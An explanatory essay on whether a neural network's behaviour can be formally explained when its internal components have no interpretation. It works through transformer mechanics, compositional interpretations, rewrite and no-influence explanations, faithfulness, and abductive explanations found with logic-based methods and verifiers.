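# Can a model be formally explained when its internal parts have no interpretation?

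## What are uninterpreted components, and what would it be to explain a model's behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The trained network specifies every step for turning an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, and anyone who has the weights can carry out those steps exactly. But no person wrote the steps, and usually no one knows what the intermediate ones represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies them. One of its foundational questions is whether a network's behaviour can be formally explained, meaning that some fact about it is derived by stated rules, when the network's parts have no known meaning.

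In October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of its language model Large 4 on a public website (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone with enough hardware can now compute the model's response to any prompt and look up each of the trillion numbers that go into it, but none of the numbers has a label. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes neural networks as mathematically "fully transparent", because every weight is open to inspection, but says their logic is "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that we generally can't read a network's formula as an account of the things the model deals with.

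Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability reverses the usual order of science. A physicist starts from observations and looks for the mathematics behind them, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the mathematics, knows it to any precision and can alter any part of it, but must run experiments to find out what it means.

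### Black boxes and opaque models

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) distinguish two reasons a model can be hard to understand. A model is a *black box* to people who do not know which function it computes, perhaps because a company keeps the weights secret. It is *opaque* to people who know the function in full but still cannot make sense of it. For example, Mistral's Large 4 was a black box to outsiders until the company released the weights. Now it is only opaque to them, as it presumably always was to Mistral's engineers. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made nearly the same distinction, between proprietary systems and systems too complex for any human to understand. Everyday usage is looser, and Tull and colleagues themselves often write "black-box"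 for any neural network.

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes this point with an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is transparent to a person only if they know elements of it that they can cite to explain another element or the output. A developer may be able to use a list of learned weights in this way, but for many other people weights are the wrong kind of thing to cite.

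Knowing how the training procedure works does not help much either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often program the procedure themselves, and finds nothing mysterious in it. It locates the obscurity in the finished model, whose weights one can inspect but not take in as a whole. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds training itself harder to understand, since even designers who watch the whole process may not understand how a network comes to learn what it learns. The paper distinguishes this from prediction opacity, the kind at issue here, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished function encodes.

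Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to identify what people don't know about neural networks. Marr held that one can study an information-processing machine at three levels: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical or numerical implementation. People know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications, but they don't know its algorithm or goal.

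### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table, the *embedding*, replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

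The layers come in two sorts, and they alternate. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, and a head moves information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors:

- a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$
- a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$
- a value, $v_i = W_V x_i$

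The head scores how much position $j$ should contribute to position $i$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ (the sum of the products of matching entries). A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that in models that write text from left to right, only the current position and earlier ones contribute. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where information comes from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from determining what information is added, which depends on the value and output matrices.

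The other kind of layer, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately and is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$ to the total, so its output is $\sigma(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$.

The small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) has 512 neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers per position, and queries, keys and values of 32 numbers each. Elhage and colleagues write that the stream in large models can have tens of thousands of numbers, though a single head often works with only 64 or 128. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

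### Diagrams, functions and meanings

Tull and colleagues describe transformers and far simpler models in the same format. A *compositional model* is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, together with a statement of which values each wire can carry and which function each box computes. They call this statement the model's semantics, a term that could mislead here because it covers only mathematical functions, not everyday meaning. The boxes are the model's *components*, and we can choose how finely to draw them. One box can represent a neuron or a whole layer, or a neuron can be split into separate boxes for its multiplications, its addition and the function $\sigma$.

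They illustrate the format with a model of how slippery the ground is outside a house. With the names removed, the model has five wires, A to E, connecting four boxes, f, g, h and k. Wire A carries one of four symbols into both f and g. Box f outputs 0 or 1 on wire B, and box g outputs a number on wire C. Box h combines B and C into a number on wire D, and box k turns D into a number on wire E. Suppose A carries the third symbol, f outputs 1, g outputs 10, h combines these into 25, and k turns 25 into 0.7. A person could check each of these steps without knowing what the model is for.

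Tull and colleagues define an *interpretation* as an assignment of "human-friendly" terms, which the bare diagram lacks, to a model's variables (the wires) and processes. An *abstract* interpretation gives what a variable represents, and a *concrete* interpretation also gives the meaning of its particular values. In an image model, labelling a variable "brightness" is abstract, and adding that 0 is dark and 1 is bright makes the interpretation concrete. The concrete meaning of a value depends on its wire, so 0.5 can mean medium brightness on one wire and medium size on another. The assignments for the model of the slippery ground are as follows.

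| Wire | Values it can carry | Abstract interpretation | Concrete interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | four symbols | season | winter, spring, summer, autumn |
| B | 0 or 1 | sprinkler | off, on |
| C | any real number | rain | millimetres of rain; zero or less is no rain |
| D | any real number | wetness | millimetres of water on the ground; zero or less is dry |
| E | any real number | slipperiness | a degree from 0 to 1; other numbers have no meaning |

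The boxes get abstract meanings too. Box f is sprinkler activation, g is average rainfall for the season, h is total moisture, and k is the effect of moisture on slipperiness. The numbers in the made-up run above are unchanged, but they now mean that in summer the sprinkler is on and 10 millimetres of rain fall, which leaves 25 millimetres of water on the ground and makes it slippery to degree 0.7.

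Interpretations are usually *partial*, covering only some variables and boxes. Tull and colleagues call an interpretation *complete* when every variable and every basic box has an abstract meaning, and complete and concrete when every value of every variable has a meaning too. This standard is stricter than it looks. Wire E can carry the number 3, which means nothing, so strictly slipperiness has no concrete interpretation, although the paper later describes it as having one. (Restricting the wire to numbers between 0 and 1 would fix this.) A real example that comes close to the ideal is a scoring system they take from Rudin, which predicts whether a released prisoner will offend again. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for five or more, subtracts one if the prisoner is 40 or over at release, and so on. Each wire carries an age, an arrest record or a score, and each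 box is a one-line rule.

The definition does not specify what makes a term human-friendly, as Tull and colleagues acknowledge, and it includes no test of whether the labels are correct. Someone could rename wire C "temperature" and box g "average temperature", and the result would count as an interpretation even if those labels were wrong, because the definition requires only that the labels fit together in type.

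### What a transformer has by default

A transformer fits the same format. To specify one, Tull and colleagues list the set of words, the sizes of the vector spaces, the embedding, the four matrices of every head, the MLP and a scheme for encoding word order; the diagram specifies the rest. The input words have a concrete interpretation, since each is a word of a natural language. But the residual stream, the query, key and value spaces, and the maps into those spaces have "no fixed meaning or interpretation by default". The interpretation is therefore partial, because people can read the model's inputs and outputs but little in between.

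The phrase "by default" matters because Tull and colleagues allow that later analysis may give some of these spaces a meaning. They mention evidence that single heads in language models sometimes capture grammatical features. In such work, a feature is a pattern in a model's internal values that somebody proposes as a unit of meaning, and it need not correspond to any component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and attention heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses.

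Some components, besides lacking labels, have values that can change without affecting the model's output. For example, the dot product of a query (2, 1) and a key (1, 3) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If we change the weights so that the first entry of every query doubles and the first entry of every key halves, the query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (0.5, 3), and the dot product is still 5. The proportions $A_{ij}$ in which the head mixes the values therefore stay the same, and so do its outputs. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix $M$ and all of its keys by the inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$ leaves every score unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the counterpart for values, where the output matrix can undo any invertible change. Elhage and colleagues point out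 that one can likewise rotate the entire residual stream, provided one also rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to it.

Some common refinements, such as rotary position encoding (which marks word order by rotating queries and keys) and sharing keys among several heads, reduce this freedom but do not eliminate it. The freedom also has practical effects. Language models store the keys of earlier tokens as they write, and some save memory by deleting entries whose keys are very similar. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), this can delete entries for different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

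A single entry of a query or key vector is therefore a poor candidate for a meaning, because its value depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The combined maps $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ do not depend on the coordinates inside the head, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement on one of the separate matrices describes how someone wrote the head down rather than the head itself. This argument limits which parts of a transformer can have meanings, but does not show that none do. MLP neurons are better candidates, because the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's total separately, which rules out most changes of coordinates. The question of what a neuron means is therefore at least well defined, even if training attaches no label to it.

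### What there is to explain

Whether a model's behaviour has an explanation depends on which fact about it we want to explain. That fact may be a single output, such as the model predicting "Obama" at the end of a particular sentence. It may be a regularity, such as the model's tendency to predict "Obama" whenever the last word is "Barack". Or it may be average performance, such as how often the model guesses the next word correctly over a large body of text. The XAI literature divides explanations more crudely into local ones, which cover one input and its output, and global ones, which Tull and colleagues observe tend to average or combine local explanations. But we can explain a regularity without combining local explanations. For word pairs such as "Barack Obama", Elhage and colleagues point to the product of the embedding matrix and the final matrix, which connects the current token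 to the next one without passing through any head. This product explains part of the pattern directly from the weights, without considering any particular sentence.

Each of these facts needs a different derivation. A single output can be derived by writing down every intermediate value in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that such a trace is a formal proof that the function takes this input to this output, but seldom a good explanation. Regularities can sometimes be derived from much less. In the model of the slippery ground, the wiring alone proves that the season can affect slipperiness only through wetness, whatever functions the boxes compute and whatever they are called. Few such results can be derived for typical neural networks, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

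Average performance is easy to establish in the slippery-ground example, where four runs cover all possible inputs. It is much harder for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ different inputs of just ten tokens. That is too many to run, so any derivation has to use less computation than running them all would.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put most weight on generalisation, or how a network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A trace of one run explains little about this. The strongest form of explanation that Tull and colleagues propose is a proof that one diagram equals another, but such a proof counts as an explanation only if people can interpret the components in it.

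### Two kinds of faithfulness

Suppose someone explains the slippery-ground model with a four-line table that lists the correct slipperiness for each season. The table leaves out the sprinkler, the rain and the water on the ground. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it *behaviourally* faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the model, but not *explanatorily* faithful. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual values. Both kinds of faithfulness come in degrees and depend on the range of inputs, since the table, for example, gives no output for a fifth symbol.

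Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further than the definition and hold that a trained network which generalises well contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can hope to recover. They argue that such success on new data would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the world. This argument is too weak to establish their thesis, because success may show that there is some structure to find without showing that there is a single best account of it. They also concede that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. The layer-by-layer test can be used whether or not the thesis is true.

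Inputs and outputs already have meanings, so anyone can check the table of four seasons against the model. Comparing the steps in between requires more, because an explanation that mentions rain predicts nothing about the number on wire C until someone decides that wire C carries rain, in millimetres. Testing a human-readable explanation for explanatory faithfulness therefore requires at least a partial interpretation of the model's internal parts. A trace needs no interpretation, because it consists of the model's own intermediate values and so matches them by construction. Since a trace can be perfectly faithful without being a good explanation, a good explanation must have more than explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be compact, and to compress information in a way that helps people understand it, unlike a zip file.

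*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) states a similar pair of conditions with an explicit margin of error, $\epsilon$. Behavioural faithfulness applies when someone redraws a model's diagram, for instance to simplify it, and requires the new diagram as a whole to compute a function within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Compositional faithfulness applies to the explanation of a diagram, and requires the function of every box to lie within $\epsilon$ of the function that its interpretation assigns to it. This adds the test of labels that Tull and colleagues left out. Box g could then be labelled "average temperature" only if the numbers it gave for the four seasons were close to those seasons' average temperatures.

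## Why is tracing an input through a transformer said not to explain its output?

Someone could try to explain a transformer's output by drawing the model's diagram and following the input through it to the output, recording what every attention head and MLP computes. Tull and colleagues conclude that, without interpretations for the components, this procedure "could not yield a rewrite explanation in our sense". A rewrite explanation is only one of three kinds of explanation that they think diagrams can provide. The other two, no-influence arguments and diagram surgery, have different requirements.

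### Arguments from wiring and surgery

A *no-influence argument* shows that a certain input cannot affect a certain output. Suppose a process turns inputs A and B into outputs C and D. B has no influence on C if some function of A alone always gives the same C as the full process. As with the slippery-ground model, the wiring alone is often enough to show this, because an input cannot influence an output if no path of wires connects the input to the output.

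Tull and colleagues illustrate this with DisCoCirc, a type of language model that turns a text into a diagram with one wire for each person or thing the text mentions. Verbs and other words are boxes on those wires. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the box for "hired" joins Alice's wire to Bob's, and a later box joins Alice's to Claire's. No path leads from Claire's wire to the end of Bob's, so nothing about Claire can affect the model's final information about Bob.

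*Diagram surgery* means changing part of a diagram and comparing the results. If the same model answers yes to "Is Bob employed?", we can replace "hired" with "fired" and check that the answer changes. The no-influence argument makes this easier because we can leave Claire out. Surgery can also mean attaching a classifier to an internal wire. If a network reads a film review word by word, a classifier that labels its internal state positive or negative can show how words like "not" and "good" change the label.

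Surgery, or replacing part of a model, is possible even in a transformer whose parts have no interpretation. But Tull and colleagues consider surgery explanatory only if the old part and its replacement both have an interpretation. They state no such condition for no-influence arguments, which they say can simplify the search for explanations or be explanatory themselves.

### How a rewrite explanation works

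Tull and colleagues call rewrite explanations the most direct and most speculative of the three kinds. A rewrite explanation shows that two diagrams are equal, typically that the model applied to a particular input equals a particular output. It consists of a list of equations between diagrams and a proof that derives the desired equation from them by replacing parts of a diagram with equal parts. Every wire and box in the listed equations must have an interpretation, though an abstract one is enough for wires. The equations may be approximate.

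The simplest example is a decision list, again taken from Rudin, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model's diagram has one wire each for sex, age and prior offences. These wires feed boxes that test the conditions. "And" boxes then combine the tests into rules. The results of the first three rules are $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, each 1 if the rule's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A last box, called "first", outputs the first non-zero value it receives, or 0 if there is none. The model's prediction is $\text{first}(R_1, R_2, R_3)$, where 1 means arrest.

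Suppose the model predicts arrest for a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. The explanation starts from two equations, in which the box that tests for ages 21 to 23 and the box that tests for two or three prior offences each equal 1 for him. Substituting these into the second rule gives $R_2 = 1 \wedge 1 = 1$, where $\wedge$ means "and". The prediction is then $\text{first}(R_1, 1, R_3)$, which equals 1 whatever $R_1$ and $R_3$ are.

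This proof doesn't use the man's sex or evaluate the first or third rule. A trace of the same run would include all three. The proof is therefore shorter than the trace and more general, since it covers everyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.

But a rewrite explanation doesn't have to improve on a trace in this way. In another of their examples, Tull and colleagues follow the input "autumn" step by step through the slippery-ground model to the conclusion that the ground is slippery. This is a trace with labels, and without the labels it would no longer be a rewrite explanation. So they object to tracing an input through a transformer because the labels are missing, not because it is a trace.

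### The loan example

Tull and colleagues' main example against models with uninterpreted parts is a language model that decides who should get a loan. Suppose we can interpret only its inputs and outputs. We notice that it treats employed homeowners as "reliable" and recommends loans for "reliable" applicants. Even so, we can't prove that it will recommend a loan for an employed homeowner.

The reason is easier to see in symbols. If $M_n$ is the function that the model computes on $n$ inputs, we can write our two observations as

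$$M_2(\text{employed}, \text{homeowner}) \approx \text{reliable}$$

$$M_2(\text{reliable}, \text{loan?}) \approx \text{yes}$$

and what we want to prove is

$$M_3(\text{employed}, \text{homeowner}, \text{loan?}) \approx \text{yes}.$$

The observations are about $M_2$, but the conclusion is about $M_3$. If we knew that $M_3(x, y, z) \approx M_2(M_2(x, y), z)$, we could substitute "reliable" for the first two inputs and reach the conclusion, provided that small errors stay small. But a model of this sort need not satisfy any such equation. It could give the right answer for every pair of inputs and something quite different for three.

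Tull and colleagues introduce the example to show what happens when a model's internal components have no interpretation, but in a footnote they attribute the failure to the lack of any relation between the two-input and three-input versions of the model. These are separate gaps. The missing equation would let us derive the recommendation using only facts about ordinary words, even without labels for the inside of the model. We would still need that equation to derive the recommendation from our two observations if every attention head had a label.

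In an actual transformer, the computations for inputs of different lengths are slightly more closely related than the example suggests, because they use the same weights. If the transformer writes from left to right, the residual streams at the first two positions are the same whether or not a third token follows. But in every layer, the third position receives values from both earlier positions, not the output of $M_2$. The proportions depend on the earlier positions' keys, and those keys and values may differ between "employed homeowner" and "reliable" even when the outputs agree. Two texts that lead to the same prediction can therefore lead to different predictions once the same word is added to both.

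Tull and colleagues contrast this with a *recurrent* network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, as its only record of what it has read. Each word is a function that turns the old state into a new one. Let $s_0$ be the initial state, and let $e$, $h$, $r$ and $\ell$ be the functions for "employed", "homeowner", "reliable" and the question about the loan. Suppose we find that

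$$h(e(s_0)) \approx r(s_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \ell(r(s_0)) \approx \text{yes}.$$

Since the state is all that the network carries forward, we can replace $h(e(s_0))$ with $r(s_0)$ inside the larger expression:

$$\ell(h(e(s_0))) \approx \ell(r(s_0)) \approx \text{yes}.$$

This counts as a rewrite explanation even though the state space has only an abstract interpretation as a space of "meanings", which Tull and colleagues describe as somewhat vague. Each word's function is more clearly labelled as the meaning of that word.

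The first step of the proof requires approximately equal states to remain approximately equal after the next function is applied, a condition that Tull and colleagues mention but treat informally. If two states are a distance $\epsilon$ apart and the next word can stretch distances by a factor of at most $K$, the new states are at most $K\epsilon$ apart. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 3$, this bound is 0.03 after one more word, which may be good enough, but about 590 after ten, which is useless. *Unitary* recurrent networks avoid this problem because each word acts as an orthogonal matrix, which leaves distances unchanged.

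In the recurrent network, it helps that everything passes through one wire, because an equation between two states then lets us substitute one text for another. The label "meaning" contributes very little to this explanation. We could also label a transformer's residual stream "the meaning of the text so far" and say that every head "updates the meaning". Tull and colleagues let the researcher or user decide which labels are meaningful, so their definition doesn't rule this out, but the loan recommendation would be no easier to prove.

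### Do Tull and colleagues argue for the requirement?

Tull and colleagues mostly build the demand for interpretation into their definition. They argue that otherwise someone could treat an uninterpreted neural network as a diagram, write out hundreds of diagrams that follow the input through every neuron in every layer, and count the result as an explanation. This argument will persuade only readers who already think that such a record explains nothing.

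In the same paper, Tull and colleagues say that a rule-based model remains interpretable however large it is, as long as every variable and process has a concrete interpretation. In the worst case, people may need a software tool to follow its decisions. By this standard, a trace through a thousand labelled rules is a rewrite explanation, so the number of diagrams can't be why a trace through a transformer isn't one. Even a trace through only five boxes would not be a rewrite explanation if the boxes were unlabelled.

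They also claim more generally that an explanation works only if it refers to interpreted terms. This is plausible for many purposes. An applicant who asks why the bank turned them down learns nothing from being told that a certain neuron had the value 0.83. But an engineer who asks why the model's output changed after a software update may need to know that value.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, count a trace as an explanation, which they call the *straightforward explanation*. They fault it only for being neither concise nor illuminating. Their definition of a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability requires it to be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities, give a causal chain without gaps, and be falsifiable. A trace seems to meet all four conditions, especially the one about the causal chain.

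This is partly a disagreement about the word "explanation", but it affects how we should judge other derivations. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the faults of a trace come in degrees, so a much shorter derivation (as in research on compact proofs) could be a better explanation even if it used no labels. Under the definition of a rewrite explanation, that shorter derivation would have the same status as the trace.

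That definition also admits some derivations that are less informative than a trace. Suppose we draw a whole language model as a single box labelled "next-word prediction". Its inputs and outputs are words, so "this input gives this output" is an equation between interpreted diagrams, and it trivially implies itself. Taken literally, the definition counts this as a rewrite explanation of the output. Tull and colleagues clearly don't intend that, because they describe the method as a way to look inside a model. But to exclude it, they would need a condition beyond interpretation, for example that the equations be about smaller parts than the diagram they explain.

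### What wiring explains without labels

In a transformer that generates text from left to right, the prediction after the third token never depends on the fifth. We can prove this without knowing what any head or neuron represents, so we can use it to test whether an explanation always requires interpreting the model's parts.

The proof uses the *causal mask*, which prevents a head from moving information from later positions to earlier ones. Before the softmax function turns a head's scores into weights, the mask replaces every score for a later position with minus infinity, so the weight $A_{ij}$ is zero whenever $j$ is greater than $i$. The mask must come first because softmax makes the weights add up to one. If the mask only deleted the later weights after softmax, a high score for token 5 would still lower all the other weights at position 3.

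We can now go through the model layer by layer:

1. At the start, the residual stream at position 3 depends only on token 3 and its place in the text.
2. An attention layer adds information from positions 1, 2 and 3 only. If the streams there depend on no token after the third, the same is true of the new stream at position 3.
3. An MLP processes each position separately, so it brings in nothing from elsewhere.

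The same reasoning applies to positions 1 and 2. Repeating it for every layer shows that the final stream at position 3, and so the prediction made from it, depends only on the first three tokens.

This is a no-influence argument, since the mask removes every path from token 5 to position 3. A diagram of a masked transformer shows that such paths are missing only if it splits each head into one box per position. Tull and colleagues draw each head as a single box that takes in and puts out all positions, so a path leads from every token to every position. Their diagram is of an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, in which every token usually does influence every position.

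Trained networks are so densely connected that tracing the connections can rarely show that an input has no effect on an output. The causal mask is an exception that designers build in. It stops later words from affecting earlier predictions, for every input and every setting of the weights, even random ones. This explains why changing the fifth word doesn't change the third prediction, but not why that prediction is "Obama". Because the mask has this effect whatever the weights are, it can't explain differences between trained models with the same wiring.

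Within those limits, it is hard to deny that the argument from the mask is an explanation. It answers a question people might ask, and each step is clearly justified. It also fits the claim that explanations must refer to interpreted terms, provided that the claim applies only to what we are explaining, since "the fifth token" and "the third prediction" have ordinary meanings. But a trace also begins with words and ends with a prediction about words, so if uninterpreted steps in the middle are acceptable in the argument from the mask, they can't be what disqualifies the trace. The more important difference is that the argument from the mask uses only one simple property that all the heads share, while the trace uses every number and covers a single input.

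### Identifying parts by what they do

Philosophers of science have an account of explanation that does not start from meanings either. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a mechanism's parts, how they interact causally, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. They cite the philosopher Carl Craver's work on neuroscience, which studies brain cells that, like the parts of a transformer, come without labels. Similarly, a heart valve helps explain how blood circulates even though it doesn't represent anything.

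A trace also falls short by the standard of this account, because it lists what every attention head put out on one occasion but doesn't show what any head does. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) explains that a system can be divided by its physical structure, such as the size and shape of its parts, or by function, meaning the roles and causal powers of the parts. Attention heads resemble structural parts, because designers fix their number and size before training. But a given head may not have one distinct job, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons and attention heads often do not map cleanly onto functional roles.

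In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply Craver's approach to neural networks. For them, a component is any unit or structure that serves a specific function in the system, so it may be a group of neurons spread over several layers. They doubt that a network's functional structure must always be described in terms of concepts.

Their main case is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections back from some neurons that seemed to detect curves. They found a circuit of around 50,000 weights across five layers, in which early neurons respond to simple edge-like patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. To check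 whether the last neurons were responding to particular curved objects instead, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One member then set weights by hand to build a curve detector with the same structure, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test of the explanation, and it is far more informative than a trace of one image. But it does not settle whether a functional role is enough without a meaning, because "curve detector" describes both what the neurons do and what their activity is about.

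The slippery-ground model gives a cleaner test if we remove its labels again. Suppose experiments show that box h computes $D = C + 15B$, which fits the earlier run, where B was 1, C was 10 and D was 25. We then know that wire B adds 15 to D when B is 1, even if we don't know that B represents a sprinkler. This explains why D was 25 rather than 10, and lets us predict what would happen if we set B to 0.

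We can't draw any conclusion about the ground. Tull and colleagues distinguish questions about a model from questions about the part of the world that it models, and they warn against confusing the two. In their example, a program correctly puts someone's risk of a stroke at 15 per cent, and an analysis shows how much each input, such as exercise habits, contributed to the figure. It would be foolish to choose a treatment on that basis, because changing one of these things in real life may change the others. A functional role seems to be enough to answer questions about the model alone, but to answer questions about the world we also need to know what the variables represent and whether the model's structure matches that of what it models.

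The rewrite explanation of the decision list already relies partly on roles. The labels of its "and" and "first" boxes describe only how outputs depend on inputs and don't refer to age or crime. Tull and colleagues accept these labels as interpretations, so their standard for boxes is closer to Kästner and Crook's than it first appears. Their standard for wires is stricter, because a wire's label must give what a variable represents.

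Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this extra requirement more precise with three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and inserting the pattern in the wrong place can make the model mistakenly treat an input as having the property. A component can contribute to a computation without meeting all three criteria. For example, it might only rescale a number so that the next layer can use it.

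### Has anyone produced a rewrite explanation?

Tull and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite explanations have not yet been shown to be useful in practice beyond rule-based and similar models. The equations they need are hard to find. In one example, a DisCoCirc model reads "Bob is in the kitchen. Claire is in the garden. Alice follows Bob." and answers "Where is Alice?" Two rules are enough to prove that it will say the kitchen: someone who follows another person is in the same place as that person, and something inside another thing is wherever that thing is. Designers could build such rules into the model or encourage them during training. Otherwise, researchers would have to discover that a trained model happens to satisfy them.

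Later work on DisCoCirc has made some progress on the last of these options. *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (2024) reports on a version of the model that answers questions about simple stories, using trapped ions as the quantum hardware. The paper proposes testing how far rules of this kind hold in a trained model, but leaves this for future work.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a demonstration. In earlier models, each box was small enough to visualise directly. The newer method finds rules that a trained model has learned by comparing whole fragments of its diagrams by how much their effects overlap. It showed that the model had learned to answer a more general question than the intended one, which explained its falling accuracy on longer stories. The method can therefore explain a regularity in a trained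 model's behaviour, including its mistakes. But a DisCoCirc diagram follows the grammar of the text, so its boxes are labelled with words before training begins. The result gives little reason to expect that anyone could find similar rules among the unlabelled heads of a transformer.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* describes a procedure called *compressive refinement* that could suit such models better. It first restructures a model into simpler parts without changing the function the model computes, and the paper gives a condition under which a more compact diagram guarantees a more concise explanation. We can check mathematically whether two diagrams compute the same function before anyone has named their parts, so the rewriting can come before the labeling, whereas in a rewrite explanation every equation must have its labels from the start.

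## Can logic explain an output without saying what the parts mean?

Rewrite explanations need labels because their equations refer to a model's internal parts. Explanations in logic-based explainable AI, also called formal XAI, refer only to the inputs and the output. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the field to work from 2018 and 2019 and presents it as an alternative to popular methods that offer no guarantees. One of those methods, SHAP, scores each input variable for its contribution to the output. In the survey's main example, a small decision tree, one of three variables has a value that fixes the output whatever the other two are. Yet that variable's exact SHAP score is 0, while the other two get −0.0625 and −0.25.

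### Which inputs are enough?

An *abductive explanation* of an output is a minimal set of input variables whose values force that output, whatever values the other variables take. In symbols, a set $S$ of variables is sufficient for the output of a model $f$ on input $x$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z,$$

where the variables in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $z$. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of variables such that changing only those variables can change the output.

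The function $f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. At the input (1, 1, 0), the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. There are two contrastive explanations, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, because setting either variable to 0 changes the output.

At (1, 1, 1), both $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ are abductive explanations, so an output can have more than one, and they need not overlap. To change the output, we now have to change $x_3$ and either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the contrastive explanations are $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Each abductive explanation shares a variable with every contrastive one, but would not if we removed any of its variables. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that this always holds, so we can work out all the explanations of one kind from all those of the other.

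The decision list predicted arrest for a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. The only abductive explanation for this prediction is his age and his prior offences, the same two facts that the rewrite explanation used, but this time we don't need labels for the boxes in between. An extension that Marques-Silva calls an inflated explanation replaces single values with sets of values. For this man it gives "aged 21 to 23, with two or more prior offences". That covers more people than the rewrite explanation, which stopped at three offences because it used only the second rule.

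### How a verifier finds an explanation

With three binary variables we can check all eight inputs, but an image has far too many possible values. Researchers instead use a *neural network verifier*, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a property of the output. It tries either to prove that the property holds over the whole range or to find a counterexample. The simplest way to find an abductive explanation is as follows:

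1. Fix every variable at its actual value.
2. Free one variable and run the verifier to see whether the output can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the variable free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the variable again.
4. Do the same for each remaining variable. The ones still fixed at the end are the explanation.

One pass is enough, because adding variables to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. But the result can depend on the order in which variables are freed. At (1, 1, 1), freeing $x_1$ first leads to $\{x_3\}$, while freeing $x_3$ first leads to $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

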